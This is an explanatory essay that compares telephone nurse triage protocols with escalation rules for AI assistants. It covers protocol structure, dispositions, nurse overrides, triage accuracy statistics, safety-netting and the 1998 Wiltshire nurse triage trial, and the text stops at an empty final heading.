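# Telephone nurse triage protocols as a model for AI escalation rules

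## How telephone nurse triage works and what an AI escalation policy is

Telephone triage means deciding by phone how urgently a caller needs care, and from whom. Health services in many countries run triage lines, and on most of them a registered nurse takes the call and works through written questions. Sweden's national line receives about 5.5 million calls a year, according to *Parents' experiences of telephone nursing when their child has a fever*. The nurse usually cannot see the patient and has little time. *Safety in Teletriage by Nurses and Physicians* (Haimi and Wheeler, 2024) puts the length of a call at two to ten minutes. People now bring the same worries to AI assistants, and the companies that build them have to decide when the software should stop answering and tell the person to see a doctor or call an ambulance. Nurse lines have made that kind of decision for decades and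 have written down much of their method.

### One call, from greeting to call-back advice

Suppose a father calls about a three-year-old with a fever. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2026), the manual for a set of protocols that North American nurse lines use, describes the usual order of a call. The nurse greets him, gives their name and title, and takes the child's name and age and a phone number. If his first words suggest an emergency, the nurse takes those details after triage and first aid. Otherwise, the nurse asks him to describe the problem in his own words, tries to identify the most serious symptom within a minute, and asks briefly about the child's medical history.

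Then the nurse picks a protocol, which is a written set of questions for one complaint. Each answer leads to another question or to a disposition. The disposition is the outcome of triage, and it specifies a level of care and how soon the patient should get it. In the most urgent cases the caller should ring for an ambulance now, and in the least urgent the patient can stay at home. Other patients need a visit today, within three days or within two weeks.

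The questions run from the most serious possibility to the least, so the first ones check for red flags, which are symptoms or facts that call for urgent care on their own. One example is purple or blood-coloured spots that do not fade under pressure, especially in a feverish child who looks ill. *Telephone Triage Case Studies* (Kaleugher, VanArsdel and colleagues, 2026) teaches school nurses to treat that rash as an emergency. If the father answers no to every question, his child can stay at home.

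Many nurses read the protocol's questions from decision support software, which also computes or suggests the disposition. A nurse who disagrees with the result may override it, either upgrading the disposition to a more urgent one or downgrading it to a less urgent one. The records do not always show these overrides. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack or stroke*, listened to recordings of Dutch calls and could not tell the final urgency in around 20% of them, because the nurse had overruled the software without entering a new level. In one example, a nurse promised an ambulance immediately while the screen still showed a much lower urgency.

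At the end of the father's call, the nurse explains how to care for the child and asks him to repeat the advice to check that he has understood it. The nurse then tells him which changes should make him call back or seek care, and by when. This step is called safety-netting. *Telephone Home Care Advice*, a newsletter from the publisher of the protocols, lists the usual reasons to call back: a serious new symptom, an illness that lasts too long, or a child who gets worse. The newsletter also recommends giving realistic time limits rather than optimistic ones. Many viral coughs last three weeks, for example, so a parent who is told to expect two will call back on day 15.

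Staff do not always work this way. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres* (Derkx et al., 2008), trained actors phoned 17 centres with complaints of low or moderate urgency, and staff at the centres did not realise the callers were actors. On the obligatory questions, staff scored an average of 21% of the agreed standard. They reached the appropriate outcome in 58% of calls, and their safety-netting also fell short.

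### Where nurse lines came from, and who answers

By the 1970s, American clinicians were giving informal telephone advice from surgeries, clinics and emergency departments, and concern about its safety dates from the same decade. Health maintenance organisations, which both insure patients and provide their care, took an interest because screening calls could save appointments for the sickest patients. The first studies, from 1977, were of doctors, who generally disliked the work. Haimi and Wheeler trace the move towards nurses to a study by Perrin and Goodman, which found that paediatric nurse practitioners handled calls as safely and proficiently as paediatricians, though slightly more slowly.

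Telephone nurse triage developed first in children's medicine. Barton Schmitt, a paediatrician at the University of Colorado, began writing telephone guidelines in 1988. Children's Hospital Colorado opened its call centre in 1992, and Kaleugher and colleagues report that it took 335,979 calls in 2025. *Implementation of After-Hours Nurse Line in an Academic Pediatric Endocrinology Practice* dates Australia's Kids Kare Line to 1993 and Swiss paediatric call centres to 1996. National lines for all ages came next. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017) dates Britain's NHS Direct to 1998 and Australia's healthdirect helpline to 2006. Sweden's line opened in 2003. The Australian line took the name 1800MEDICARE on 1 January 2026, according to WA Health's *1800MEDICARE* page.

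Who answers the phone varies by country. In Australia, a registered nurse answers with the help of decision support tools and may suggest anything from a pharmacy to the emergency services, according to the Australian Government Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *1800MEDICARE stakeholder information kit* (2026). *Video triage of children with respiratory symptoms at a medical helpline* reports that nurses, who must use an electronic triage tool, take most calls to Copenhagen's 1813 line and doctors take the rest. In Israel, Clalit Health Services has paediatricians on its children's line. Operators at Belgium's joint emergency centre answer the 1733 number for complaints that do not threaten life, according to *The feasibility of teleconsultations in unplanned primary care*. In England, Scotland and Wales, a lay adviser asks the first round of questions from a script.

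Such differences make it hard to apply one triage line's results to another. Haimi and Wheeler complain that researchers often pool decision makers with very different training, including some with no clinical training, and report a single figure for the safety of "telephone triage".

### The AI version of the decision

An escalation policy is the set of rules by which an AI assistant stops handling a matter alone and either directs the user to a person or service or alerts one itself. It is roughly equivalent to a nurse's list of dispositions. Its designers have to decide how much of each part to specify in writing.

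One option is an explicit rule, a written condition and required action that people can read, test and change separately from the model. An example is "If the user reports chest pain and trouble breathing, tell them to call an ambulance before anything else." The other option is learned judgment, where the model decides based on its training and no written rule determines the result.

A doctor can read a written rule for chest pain, object to it and have it revised without changing the model, and an auditor can check past conversations against it. But the rule covers only what its writers foresaw, and the system still has to recognise that "an elephant sitting on me" means chest pain. Learned judgment can handle odd phrasing and combinations of symptoms that nobody listed. But when it goes wrong, there is no line of text to correct, and retraining the model to fix one answer may alter others.

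A designer can also combine written rules with the model's judgment. The model might interpret the user's words and pass the facts to a written rule, which determines the action. Or the rule might set a minimum urgency that the model can raise but not lower. Nurse lines also combine rules and judgment. The protocol fixes the questions and the dispositions, while the nurse decides whether "he's breathing a bit funny" counts as a yes to a question about trouble breathing, and may override the result.

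Some evidence suggests that a triage call can follow written questions without sounding stilted. Sexton, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage*, interviewed 25 British patients and carers, who often found lay advisers scripted and inflexible. They described clinicians as more natural, even when they knew the clinicians also had set questions. One man said it felt like "two people having a conversation". Haimi (2026), in *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare*, searched the literature up to October 2024 and found that most studies of AI triage came from emergency departments, with few from telephone lines.

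### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

A triager can under-triage, assigning less urgent care than the patient needs, or over-triage, assigning more. Researchers measure these errors using sensitivity, the share of true emergencies that triagers mark as urgent, and specificity, the share of non-emergencies that they mark as not urgent.

Take a line that receives 10,000 calls, of which 200 are emergencies, and give it a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

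| | Urgent disposition | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not an emergency | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,140 | 7,860 | 10,000 |

The line misses 20 emergencies. It gives 2,140 people an urgent disposition, but only 180 of them (8.4%) have a true emergency. The other 1,960 did not need to go in.

That last figure is low, despite the test's respectable accuracy, because emergencies are rare. Before triage there are 49 harmless calls for every dangerous one. An urgent disposition multiplies the odds of an emergency by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), which raises them from 1 to 49 to only about 1 to 11. Even at a specificity of 98%, far better than most triage lines could achieve, there would be more needless referrals (196) than real ones (180). Emergencies may be even rarer on a general-purpose AI assistant. If they occurred in 20 of 10,000 conversations,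 fewer than 1% of urgent dispositions would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity.

The line could be stricter about whom it sends in, but then it would miss more emergencies. Serious and trivial illnesses often start with the same symptoms, and a telephone call conveys only part of what a doctor would notice in the room, so any cut-off will misclassify some patients. If the line became more cautious, raising sensitivity to 95% and lowering specificity to 70%, it would catch ten more emergencies and send in 980 more people needlessly, or 98 for each additional emergency caught. Better questions can improve both figures at once, but with any given set of questions, someone has to decide how many needless trips are acceptable to catch one more emergency.

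Ambulance services have made that choice very differently. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* cites a review in which call handlers' sensitivity for time-critical conditions ranged from 78% to 95.6% and their specificity ranged from 15.4% to 83.8%.

Haimi and Wheeler class over-referral as probably safe but wasteful, and under-referral as the error that can harm patients. This seems right for the individual caller but less clearly right for other emergency patients. Over-referral can add to crowding in emergency departments, and *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage* (Schmitz-Grosz, Sommer-Meyer and colleagues, 2025) links crowding to delayed and poorer care.

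The rarity of emergencies also makes a single accuracy score nearly useless. A triage line that told all 10,000 callers to stay at home would be right 98% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the line in the table. Real data show a similar effect. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* quotes a review that found telephone triage safe for 97% of all patients who contacted out-of-hours care, for 89% of those with high urgency, and for only 46% in studies of high-risk groups.

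### Who says which calls were emergencies?

In the table, we already know which 200 calls were emergencies. Researchers in a real study have to find out, and they have used expert opinion, later hospital use or final diagnosis to do so. The choice of standard affects the result a good deal. Lake and colleagues describe a review of studies that measured how often telephone advice was appropriate. The rates ranged from 44% to 98%, and the studies defined "appropriate" differently.

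In the expert-opinion method, clinicians listen to the recording or see the patient and judge what the disposition should have been. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) used a seven-point scale, from severe under-triage through optimal to severe over-triage, which separated dangerous errors from minor ones. Experts differ, but *Factors associated with undertriage in patients classified by the need to visit a hospital by telephone triage*, a Japanese study, took the judgment of visiting doctors as correct without testing whether the doctors agreed with one another.

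The measured accuracy of telephone triage can depend on who reviews the decisions. In a study of a Swiss children's line, Schmitz-Grosz and colleagues had hospital staff rate the telephone decisions for 556 children who arrived at an emergency department after a call. The staff found 78.2% of the decisions appropriate. A panel of telemedicine specialists then listened to the 121 calls whose decisions the staff had marked as wrong, and the figure rose to 91.7%. Because the panel reviewed only those calls, it could only raise the figure. Some of the authors also work for Medgate, which runs the line. The higher figure therefore deserves less weight than the lower one, and neither covers the children who stayed at home.

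Triage decisions can also be checked against later hospital use, which doesn't require a panel. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England*, linked 98,946 calls to hospital records and looked for emergency visits and admissions in the next 24 hours. This method makes it easy to study many calls, but a hospital visit is a poor proxy for an emergency at the time of the call. The patient may have got worse afterwards or gone in about something else. The nurse may also have told the patient to go to hospital if the pain got worse. If it did, good safety-netting is recorded as a triage error. In this study, more than two thirds of the patients who went to an emergency department went home without being admitted.

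The same measure can also miss errors. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description and interpersonal communication*, a Danish study, put potential under-triage at 0.04% of calls. It counted only cases with a second call for an ambulance within a time limit, so it left out patients whose own doctor admitted them and some who died.

For a condition such as stroke, the final diagnosis comes closest to the truth, because researchers can check whether the caller had one. But how thoroughly doctors look for a stroke depends on the triage decision being tested. In *Additional predictors of stroke and transient ischaemic attack in BEFAST positive patients*, a Dutch study, some patients had a brain scan and a neurologist's opinion, while others had only a general practitioner's judgment based on symptoms. A caller whom the nurse wrongly reassured may never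 get the scan that would reveal the mistake. Researchers try to catch such mistakes by checking patients' records over the following weeks. In *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage*, another Dutch study, researchers did this for 30 days and thought the remaining errors were too few to change their main findings. That is plausible for heart attacks, but less so for a brief stroke that leaves no trace.

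Judging a nurse's decision by the final diagnosis also relies on facts that nobody had at the time. If a caller has a drooping face and slurred speech, the nurse should send an ambulance, but the call would count as over-triage if the hospital later found a migraine.

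## The Schmitt-Thompson protocols used by North American nurse lines

Many nurses in North America use protocols written by two doctors to turn a caller's description into a disposition. Barton Schmitt, a Colorado paediatrician, writes the children's set, and David Thompson writes the adult set. Their company, Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, says on its web page *Gold-Standard Nurse Telehealth Triage Guidelines* that 95% of North American medical call centres are its customers. In most American states, a nurse who gives advice by phone must use standardised protocols of some kind. The law treats such advice as medical practice and holds the supervising doctor responsible for it.

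The 2026 user's guide from Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content describes the version for doctors' offices, which has 265 protocols for children and 268 for adults. According to the company, which publishes the protocols, the set covers over 98% of medical calls, makes advice more consistent and reduces errors and legal liability.

### Choosing the protocol

When the father calls about his feverish three-year-old, the nurse types "fever" and the software lists the protocols that might fit. Most protocols cover a symptom, such as a cough or vomiting. Others cover a disease that a doctor has already diagnosed, such as asthma, or one that most adults can recognise, such as lice. Each disease protocol includes a definition, and the nurse should not accept a caller's own diagnosis unless the caller's description matches it. The definition of athlete's foot, for instance, includes a reminder that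 the rash is usually something else in children under ten.

Callers often report several symptoms, and the nurse should follow the protocol for the most serious one. If none is serious, the nurse picks the symptom most likely to need a visit, so an earache comes before a cough. If still unsure, the nurse asks which symptom worries the caller most. If the answer is fever and a child has other symptoms, the nurse moves on to the caller's second concern, because the protocols for other symptoms already include questions about fever. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content estimates that 5 to 10% of calls need two protocols, usually because the symptoms come from unrelated parts of the body. In those calls, the caller gets the more urgent of the two dispositions.

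Each protocol may also contain prompts to switch to one that fits the case better. In the children's fever protocol, the nurse should switch if the child has had a seizure, has confused speech, developed the fever within a day of a vaccination or has been exposed to great heat. These prompts always come after the questions about life-threatening emergencies, so a nurse who has opened the wrong protocol still asks those questions first.

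The company warns that using the wrong protocol "can cause serious triage errors". The choice of protocol determines every later question. A nurse who mistakes heatstroke for an ordinary fever could follow every instruction and still ask questions written for the wrong illness.

*Pediatric telephone triage protocols* (Wachter, 1999) tested how much nurses vary in their choice of protocol. A mock parent phoned 12 paediatric emergency nurses with 15 standard respiratory cases, and the nurses chose from nine commercial protocols. As a group, they used an average of three different protocols per case. Even when using the same protocol, nurses reached as many as four different levels of urgency for the same case. Their agreement on the disposition was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Of the nurses, 42% admitted deliberately deviating from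 the protocols at least once.

Nurses who do this work every day may be more consistent. *Published Research*, Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's annotated list of studies, cites a 2002 study by Belman and colleagues in which call-centre nurses agreed on 80% of simulated calls. That figure is not directly comparable with Wachter's, because nurses who use a few dispositions for most callers will often agree by chance.

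Nurses sometimes choose the wrong protocol because they decide early in the call how urgent the problem is, then look for one that matches. Massaro (2023), in *Critical Thinking in Telehealth Triage*, a newsletter from the same publisher, calls this "protocol shopping". Massaro also warns of a "wellness bias", in which nurses may explain away a serious symptom because they believe that children are basically healthy.

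### From 911 to home care

Within a protocol, each group of questions belongs to one disposition. The first group leads to 911, the American emergency number, and the last leads to care at home. If the caller answers yes to a question, the nurse assigns that group's disposition and can stop asking questions, because the doctor who sees the patient will take the rest of the history.

The table gives the main dispositions for office hours. The percentages come from *Top telephone triage dispositions*, an informal analysis of about 3.5 million calls in 2025 by ClearTriage, which sells the protocols as software.

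| Disposition | Intended for | Adult calls | Child calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 911 now | Life-threatening emergencies | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Go to the emergency department now | Symptoms that need its resources | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| Go to emergency or urgent care now, or to the office if the doctor approves | Emergent symptoms that some offices can manage | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Go to the office now | Less pressing symptoms, preferably seen within two hours | 6.6% | 4.2% |
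| Office visit today | Urgent symptoms or great discomfort | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| Office visit today or tomorrow | Non-urgent symptoms | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Office visit within three days | Persistent symptoms that are not getting worse | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Office visit within two weeks | Chronic or recurrent symptoms that are not getting worse | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| Home care | Mild symptoms | 11.5% | 37.6% |

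The remaining calls ended in less common ways, such as a call back from the doctor or a referral to a poison centre. ClearTriage suggests that adults wait until they are sicker to phone, while parents call early.

Within one level, the nurse can ask the questions in any order and skip any the caller has already answered. But the nurse must know the answer to every question at that level before moving down to the next.

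*Clinical decision support improves quality of telephone triage documentation* (North, Richards and colleagues, 2014) describes a different design, the Mayo Clinic's own program, in which 43 of the 140 algorithms branch extensively and a single algorithm may contain several hundred questions. A large branching tree is much harder for a doctor to review than a ranked list, which can be read down the page. Nurses' notes were more detailed with the Mayo software, though, with an average of 36.7 symptom details compared with 10.7 before it. The researchers compared only 50 notes from each period and did not test whether patients got better care.

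The user's guide gives an example for adults with neurological symptoms. Numbness of the face, arm or leg on one side of the body that began suddenly and is still present means calling 911 now. Weakness on one side that came on gradually over days or weeks and is still present means going to the office now.

Suppose a woman phones because her left arm is numb. The nurse asks how it started. The guide defines a sudden symptom as one that reached its worst within seconds or minutes, and patients can often recall what they were doing at the time. If her arm went numb while she was pouring coffee, she answers yes to the top-level question about sudden numbness. The nurse tells her to call 911 and leaves the remaining questions to the hospital. A man whose leg has grown weaker over two weeks answers no to that question. If he also answers no to the others above the office level, he reaches the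 one about gradual weakness and should see a doctor within half a day. That question makes an exception for a chronic or recurrent symptom that has lasted more than four weeks. The nurse has not diagnosed a stroke in either case, and the company tells nurses not to diagnose over the phone.

Timing also matters in the protocol for abdominal pain in women. Mild to moderate pain that has been constant for more than two hours calls for emergency or urgent care now, unless the practice prefers to see the patient itself. A patient with mild cramps that have come and gone for more than 48 hours can be seen today or tomorrow.

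Nurses sometimes need to do more than tell a caller to dial 911. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises against long instructions, but allows 15 seconds for advice that could save a life, such as how to help a choking person. If the patient is alone, the nurse should phone back after five minutes to check that the patient has called 911. With a suicidal or drug-intoxicated patient, the nurse stays on the line while a colleague calls 911.

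Asking the most urgent questions first helps only once a nurse picks up. In *Streamlining Telephone Triage*, Yowell, Chernak and Albery (2026) found that staff at UCHealth, a Colorado health system that uses these protocols, had escalated 68% of calls as emergent when only 12.5% needed an emergent disposition from a nurse. Over-triage itself endangered patients, because so many calls had the same priority that callers with real emergencies were waiting too long. The team responded by introducing a list of red flags.

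### Who may change the disposition

Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content lets nurses upgrade a disposition on their own judgment and calls this "medically safe care". A nurse might do so because of a complicated medical history, several fairly serious symptoms at once or a long journey to the nearest hospital. The company discourages downgrades, which it says may have legal consequences, and advises that nurses generally not make them independently. The 2024 edition of its guide referred nurses to a longer discussion of downgrading in a section available only to paying customers.

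The rule can be written as a formula. Number the dispositions so that a higher number means more urgent care. Let *p* be the level from the protocol, *q* the level from a second protocol if the nurse needed one, and *n* the level the nurse thinks right. If the nurse never downgrades, then

final level = max(*p*, *q*, *n*).

For a given set of answers, the nurse's opinion can only add people to the urgent group. Sensitivity therefore stays the same or rises, and specificity stays the same or falls. The rule causes extra visits when nurses worry needlessly.

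A further instruction is that a patient who sounds very sick or weak to the nurse should come in immediately, even if the answer to every question is no. For a child, the nurse asks what the child is doing now or, if the child is asleep, how they were acting beforehand. The nurse can notice things that the written questions don't cover. Massaro gives similar advice about calls that sound odd.

Callers can raise the urgency too. If a caller insists on being seen, the nurse should always arrange it. The company justifies this on medical grounds and also says that a bad outcome is hard to defend legally if the nurse refused a visit the patient had asked for.

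A nurse can still lower the urgency by accident. Massaro gives the example of a leading question, "You aren't having trouble breathing, right?", which makes it harder for the caller to disagree. If a caller who is having trouble breathing agrees that they aren't, the protocol will produce a less urgent disposition, and the record will show no override.

Doctors have more freedom than nurses to downgrade calls. *Reducing after-hours referrals by an after-hours call center with second-level physician triage* (Kempe, 2000) reports that about a third of the practices using Denver's children's line chose to have a doctor review the calls that nurses thought needed after-hours care. According to the company's summary of that study, the reviews cut emergency referrals by almost half. *Outcomes associated with pediatric after-hours care by call centers* (2003), a study of four American children's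 lines, found that the odds of an urgent visit were 42% lower after a doctor's review than when nurses referred children directly. Some of those children never saw anyone, and neither result shows whether the doctors kept the right children at home.

A doctor who thinks a question is at the wrong level can also change the protocol. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content estimates that 10 to 20% of call centres make such changes. It advises them to apply each change to every call, rather than only to one doctor's patients, and warns that editing one protocol may make it inconsistent with others. The company revises the whole set every year. It counts moving a question to a different disposition as a major change, which a call centre's medical director should review before approving the update.

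### Safety-netting and what callers remember

A no during the call may become a yes that night, which is why the nurse ends with call-back advice. For a child with a sore throat, the parent should call back if:

- the sore throat is the main symptom and lasts over 48 hours;
- it comes with a cold and lasts over five days;
- a fever lasts over three days; or
- the child gets worse.

At the very least, the nurse gives the last of these and makes sure that the parent knows how to recognise it.

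Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content rejects listing every danger, because nobody could cover them all and trying would frighten the caller. Clinicians differ a good deal on how much to say. In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, clinicians responded to written cases, including one about chest pain. Some told the patient to return if the pain came back. One said to call an ambulance for severe pain that lasted more than ten minutes, with sweating and pain going into the arms. The more specific advice is more useful to a patient who wakes at night and has to decide what to do, but it could falsely reassure someone with only some of those symptoms. A review of research on family doctors, *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*, found that patients were more likely to accept and follow such advice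 when it addressed their own concerns. They were also more confident about coming back when the doctor explained the reasons for the advice and any uncertainty about the diagnosis.

The company also tells nurses to keep home-care advice to about three instructions of two or three sentences each, so that callers will remember them. Three may already be too many. Selic, Svab and colleagues followed 250 patients at a Slovenian practice for *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* (2011). Receiving three instructions multiplied the odds of poor recall by about 26, and receiving four by about 57. These estimates are very imprecise (the first could be anywhere from 3 to 215), and the patients returned after an average of 47 days, far longer than most callers need to remember advice about a fever. Still, a parent who gets three instructions and the four conditions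 for a sore throat has seven things to remember.

Teach-back, in which nurses ask callers to repeat the advice, has shown only a modest benefit on the phone. In *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, Morony, Weir and colleagues (2018) trained 15 nurses on an Australian pregnancy and parenting line at staggered dates and surveyed 637 callers about a week after their calls. Callers to trained nurses were no more likely to feel that they had enough information. Among the 127 callers with poor health literacy, the odds of feeling confident to act and of knowing what steps to take were more than twice as high if the nurse had been trained, but the group was small and chance could explain the difference. The nurses thought they communicated better after the training. The trial relied on callers' ratings, so it cannot show how accurately they remembered the advice.

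Asking callers whether they understood is also a poor check. Hansen and Hunskaar (2011), in *Understanding of and adherence to advice after telephone counselling by nurse*, interviewed 100 Norwegian callers, and 99 said they had understood the nurse. Researchers in Quebec compared what 4,696 callers to a nurse line remembered two to five days later with what the nurses had recorded. The nurses had advised 42% of callers to seek further care, and 39% of callers said they had received such advice. The totals are close because errors in both directions partly cancelled out. Of all callers, 15% did not report advice to seek care that was on record, and 12% reported such advice when none was on record. More than a third of the callers told to seek care (15 of every 42) therefore did not report it afterwards.

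Memory for call-back advice is similar. In *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, researchers listened to recorded calls and then asked patients whether the clinician had said what to do if the problem got worse. Of 55 patients who had received such advice, 38 remembered it. Of 35 who had received none, 13 thought they had. The notes mentioned the advice in only 64% of the consultations where a clinician gave it and notes were available, so an auditor who relied on them would also be misled. A written copy might help both patients and auditors, and the company offers handouts that nurses can email. In *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, British family doctors seeing patients face to face gave the advice only verbally for 97% of the problems where they gave any.

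Callers do not always follow advice that they remember. In a 2006 study, Kempe and colleagues compared the Denver nurses' recommendations with later medical visits for 32,968 calls about children insured by Kaiser Permanente. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content cites the study as evidence of safety. About 74% of families told to seek urgent care followed the advice, as did the same share of those told to stay at home, but only 44% of those told to see a doctor the next day did so.

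*Optimizing the Use of Telephone Nursing Advice for Upper Respiratory Infection Symptoms* (2015) examined 237,824 calls from adults whom Kaiser nurses in Northern California had advised to treat coughs, colds and similar complaints at home. The nurses used Kaiser's own protocols. About 20% of the callers called again within a week. Nearly half of these got an appointment, and nurses sent 138 callers to an emergency department. The researchers considered the original advice sufficient in 88% of cases, though they could not count people who booked appointments online instead of phoning.

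The protocols also treat a repeat call as a warning, even without a new symptom. The patient should be seen after three calls about the same problem, and the nurse should consider arranging a visit after two calls in 12 hours about the same or a worsening condition. The only exception is a second call to confirm a drug dose. The company reasons that either the advice has not reassured the caller or the patient is sicker than they sounded.

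### What happened to the children

The 2006 Denver study also counted children who were hospitalized within 24 hours even though nurses had not referred them urgently. There was one such case for every 599 calls, or about 55 in all. No child died within a week of a call. The risk of a possible missed referral was higher for babies under six weeks, children over 12 and calls after 11 p.m.

*Outcomes associated with pediatric after-hours care by call centers* reported a similar rate, one in 481 calls, from a survey of 1,561 families. At that rate, the sample would include only about three such children. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 152 to one in 1,538.

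As with overall accuracy, these rates look good partly because serious illness is rare. Another study, at one children's call centre in 2005 and 2006, looked instead at children admitted to hospital within a day of a call. Nurses had given an estimated 6% of them a non-urgent disposition. Suppose a line takes 10,000 calls, 300 of the children are admitted within a day, and nurses had given 18 of those a non-urgent disposition. The line has missed one admission in every 556 calls, or 6% of admissions. The 6% is the relevant figure for a parent whose child is seriously ill. The missed children in that study had shorter hospital stays, averaging 1.6 days compared with 2.8 for those whom nurses had sent in, which suggests that many were less ill.

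The Denver centre aimed to miss no child who needed the emergency department and to over-refer no more than 10%, according to *Pediatric call centers fast track urgent care* in Contemporary Pediatrics. No line that keeps nearly half its callers at home, as Denver's did, can meet the first goal. On the second goal, emergency doctors who examined the children judged 90% of the centre's urgent referrals appropriate in a study from 2000.

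Another centre that used Schmitt's protocols did worse. *Evaluation of an after-hours call center* (2014) reviewed the records of 220 children whom nurses had sent to an emergency department and classed 73 of the referrals (33%) as non-essential, meaning that the child neither needed immediate evaluation nor went on to need tests, complex treatment, a specialist or admission. The protocol for fever in children over three months was the most common source of these referrals. The researchers recommended reviewing it, along with the protocols for vomiting, head injury, headache and sore throat. They did not follow the children whom nurses had kept at home, so the study cannot show how many seriously ill children a less cautious fever protocol would miss.

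The Denver results may not apply to other nurse lines. Schmitt has directed the Denver centre since it began, and he told AnswerStat, a trade magazine for medical call centres, that he tests his protocols there. Its nurses work with him, and its emergency doctors complain to him directly when the line sends in too many children. A nurse line that only buys the software has neither advantage. The Denver calls in the 2006 study also date from 1999 to 2003, and the company has revised the protocols every year since.

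## The 1998 Wiltshire trial and later studies of nurse telephone safety

The Denver researchers counted children whom nurses had missed but had no comparison group, so their studies cannot show whether doctors taking the same calls would have missed fewer. A randomised trial can make that comparison. *Safety and effectiveness of nurse telephone consultation* (Lattimer, George and colleagues, 1998) reports a year-long trial that began in January 1997 with a cooperative of 55 general practitioners, who shared evening and weekend calls from 97,000 patients in and around Salisbury in Wiltshire, England.

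### Nurses on random evenings

The researchers randomised evenings and weekends rather than patients. They split the year into 26 two-week blocks, each containing a pair of each weekday evening and a pair of weekends. This gave 156 pairs, and they used random numbers to choose which one of each pair would have nurses on duty. Doctors chose their shifts without knowing which would have nurses, and patients found out only when they called. The main trial did not include calls after 11.15 p.m.

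When nurses were on duty, a receptionist took the patient's details and passed the call to one of them. The team had hired six experienced nurses and trained them for six weeks. The nurses assessed callers using a decision support program called TAS, and could give advice, refer the patient to a doctor or contact the ambulance service. When no nurse was on duty, the receptionist passed a message to the doctor on duty, who was often in a car in the countryside.

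In the trial, calls about children under one, which made up 9% of calls in the nurse periods, always went to a doctor. So did second calls about the same patient on the same day, unless a nurse had asked the caller to ring back and the patient had improved. Anyone who asked for a doctor could also speak to one. These explicit escalation rules kept some of the riskier calls away from the nurses, so the trial cannot show that nurses could safely have handled those calls alone.

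Nurses handled 49.8% of their calls without a doctor. Compared with the other periods, doctors gave 69% less telephone advice, saw 38% fewer patients at the cooperative's centres and made 23% fewer home visits. The lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *A randomised controlled trial of nurse telephone triage* (Lattimer, 1998), gives the outcomes for each arm.

| Outcome after a call | Nurse periods (7,184 calls) | Doctor periods (7,308 calls) |
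|---|---|---|
| Death within seven days | 58 | 67 |
| Emergency admission within 24 hours | 375 | 440 |
| Emergency admission within three days | 428 | 507 |
| Emergency department visit within three days | 412 | 398 |

Chance would not easily explain the drop in admissions. Lattimer and colleagues suggest that a doctor on the road may find it simpler to visit than to ring back, and that some doctors struggle to refuse a visit they think unnecessary. They believe this also explains the fall in admissions. But nurses could also have kept people at home who belonged in hospital, and the researchers accept that their data cannot rule this out.

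There were two complaints about the nurse periods and 14 about the others. In one of the two, a nurse gave telephone advice to the mother of a young adult with difficulty breathing. The mother rang again 20 minutes later and then called an ambulance herself. The hospital diagnosed a chest infection and anxiety and sent the patient home.

Bunn, Byrne and Kendall (2005) report in *The effects of telephone consultation and triage on healthcare use* that the nurses cost £81,237 a year and that overall costs fell by more than £100,000. The cooperative itself did not necessarily save money, since Lattimer describes the nurses as an additional cost for a cooperative of its size.

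### What the trial could show about deaths

Most trials test for a difference between two treatments. If a small trial finds none, the treatments may be equally good, or the trial may have had too few patients to tell. Proving exact equality would take an infinite number of patients, so researchers running an equivalence trial decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment could be and still count as equal. They then check whether the results rule out anything worse.

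Lattimer and colleagues set the limit for deaths at 125% of the number in the doctor periods, which came to 83 after a small adjustment for the number of calls. The nurse periods had 58 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval that extended up to 75. Because 75 is below 83, the researchers declared the two services equivalent.

The limit was generous, though, allowing about 17 more deaths than in the doctor periods, or one for every 210 calls that nurses handled alone. The results are somewhat more reassuring. Lattimer calculates that the true difference lay between about four fewer deaths and two more per 1,000 calls; the upper figure would have meant about 14 extra deaths over the year. The trial is therefore good evidence against a disaster, but it could not have detected a few deaths from missed heart attacks.

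Those few deaths would have been especially hard to see because the researchers counted deaths from any cause. The average age at death was 83, and many of these patients would have died regardless of who answered the phone. Half the calls in the nurse periods also went on to a doctor, which made the two arms more alike. That kind of overlap makes success harder to claim in an ordinary trial but easier in an equivalence trial. The researchers planned a confidential audit of every death, which could find individual errors that would not show up in the totals.

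Narrowing the margin from 25% to 5% would have required about 25 times as many patients, because the number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the margin. The researchers had calculated that they needed 5,455 patients in each arm, so the narrower margin would have required about 136,000 in each.

The choice of equivalence limit can also change the conclusion. In the journal article, emergency department visits count as equivalent under the 125% limit. In the thesis, Lattimer used a limit of 0.35 percentage points and could not declare equivalence, because the same data were compatible with a rise of up to 1.04 points.

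### More contacts for the same money

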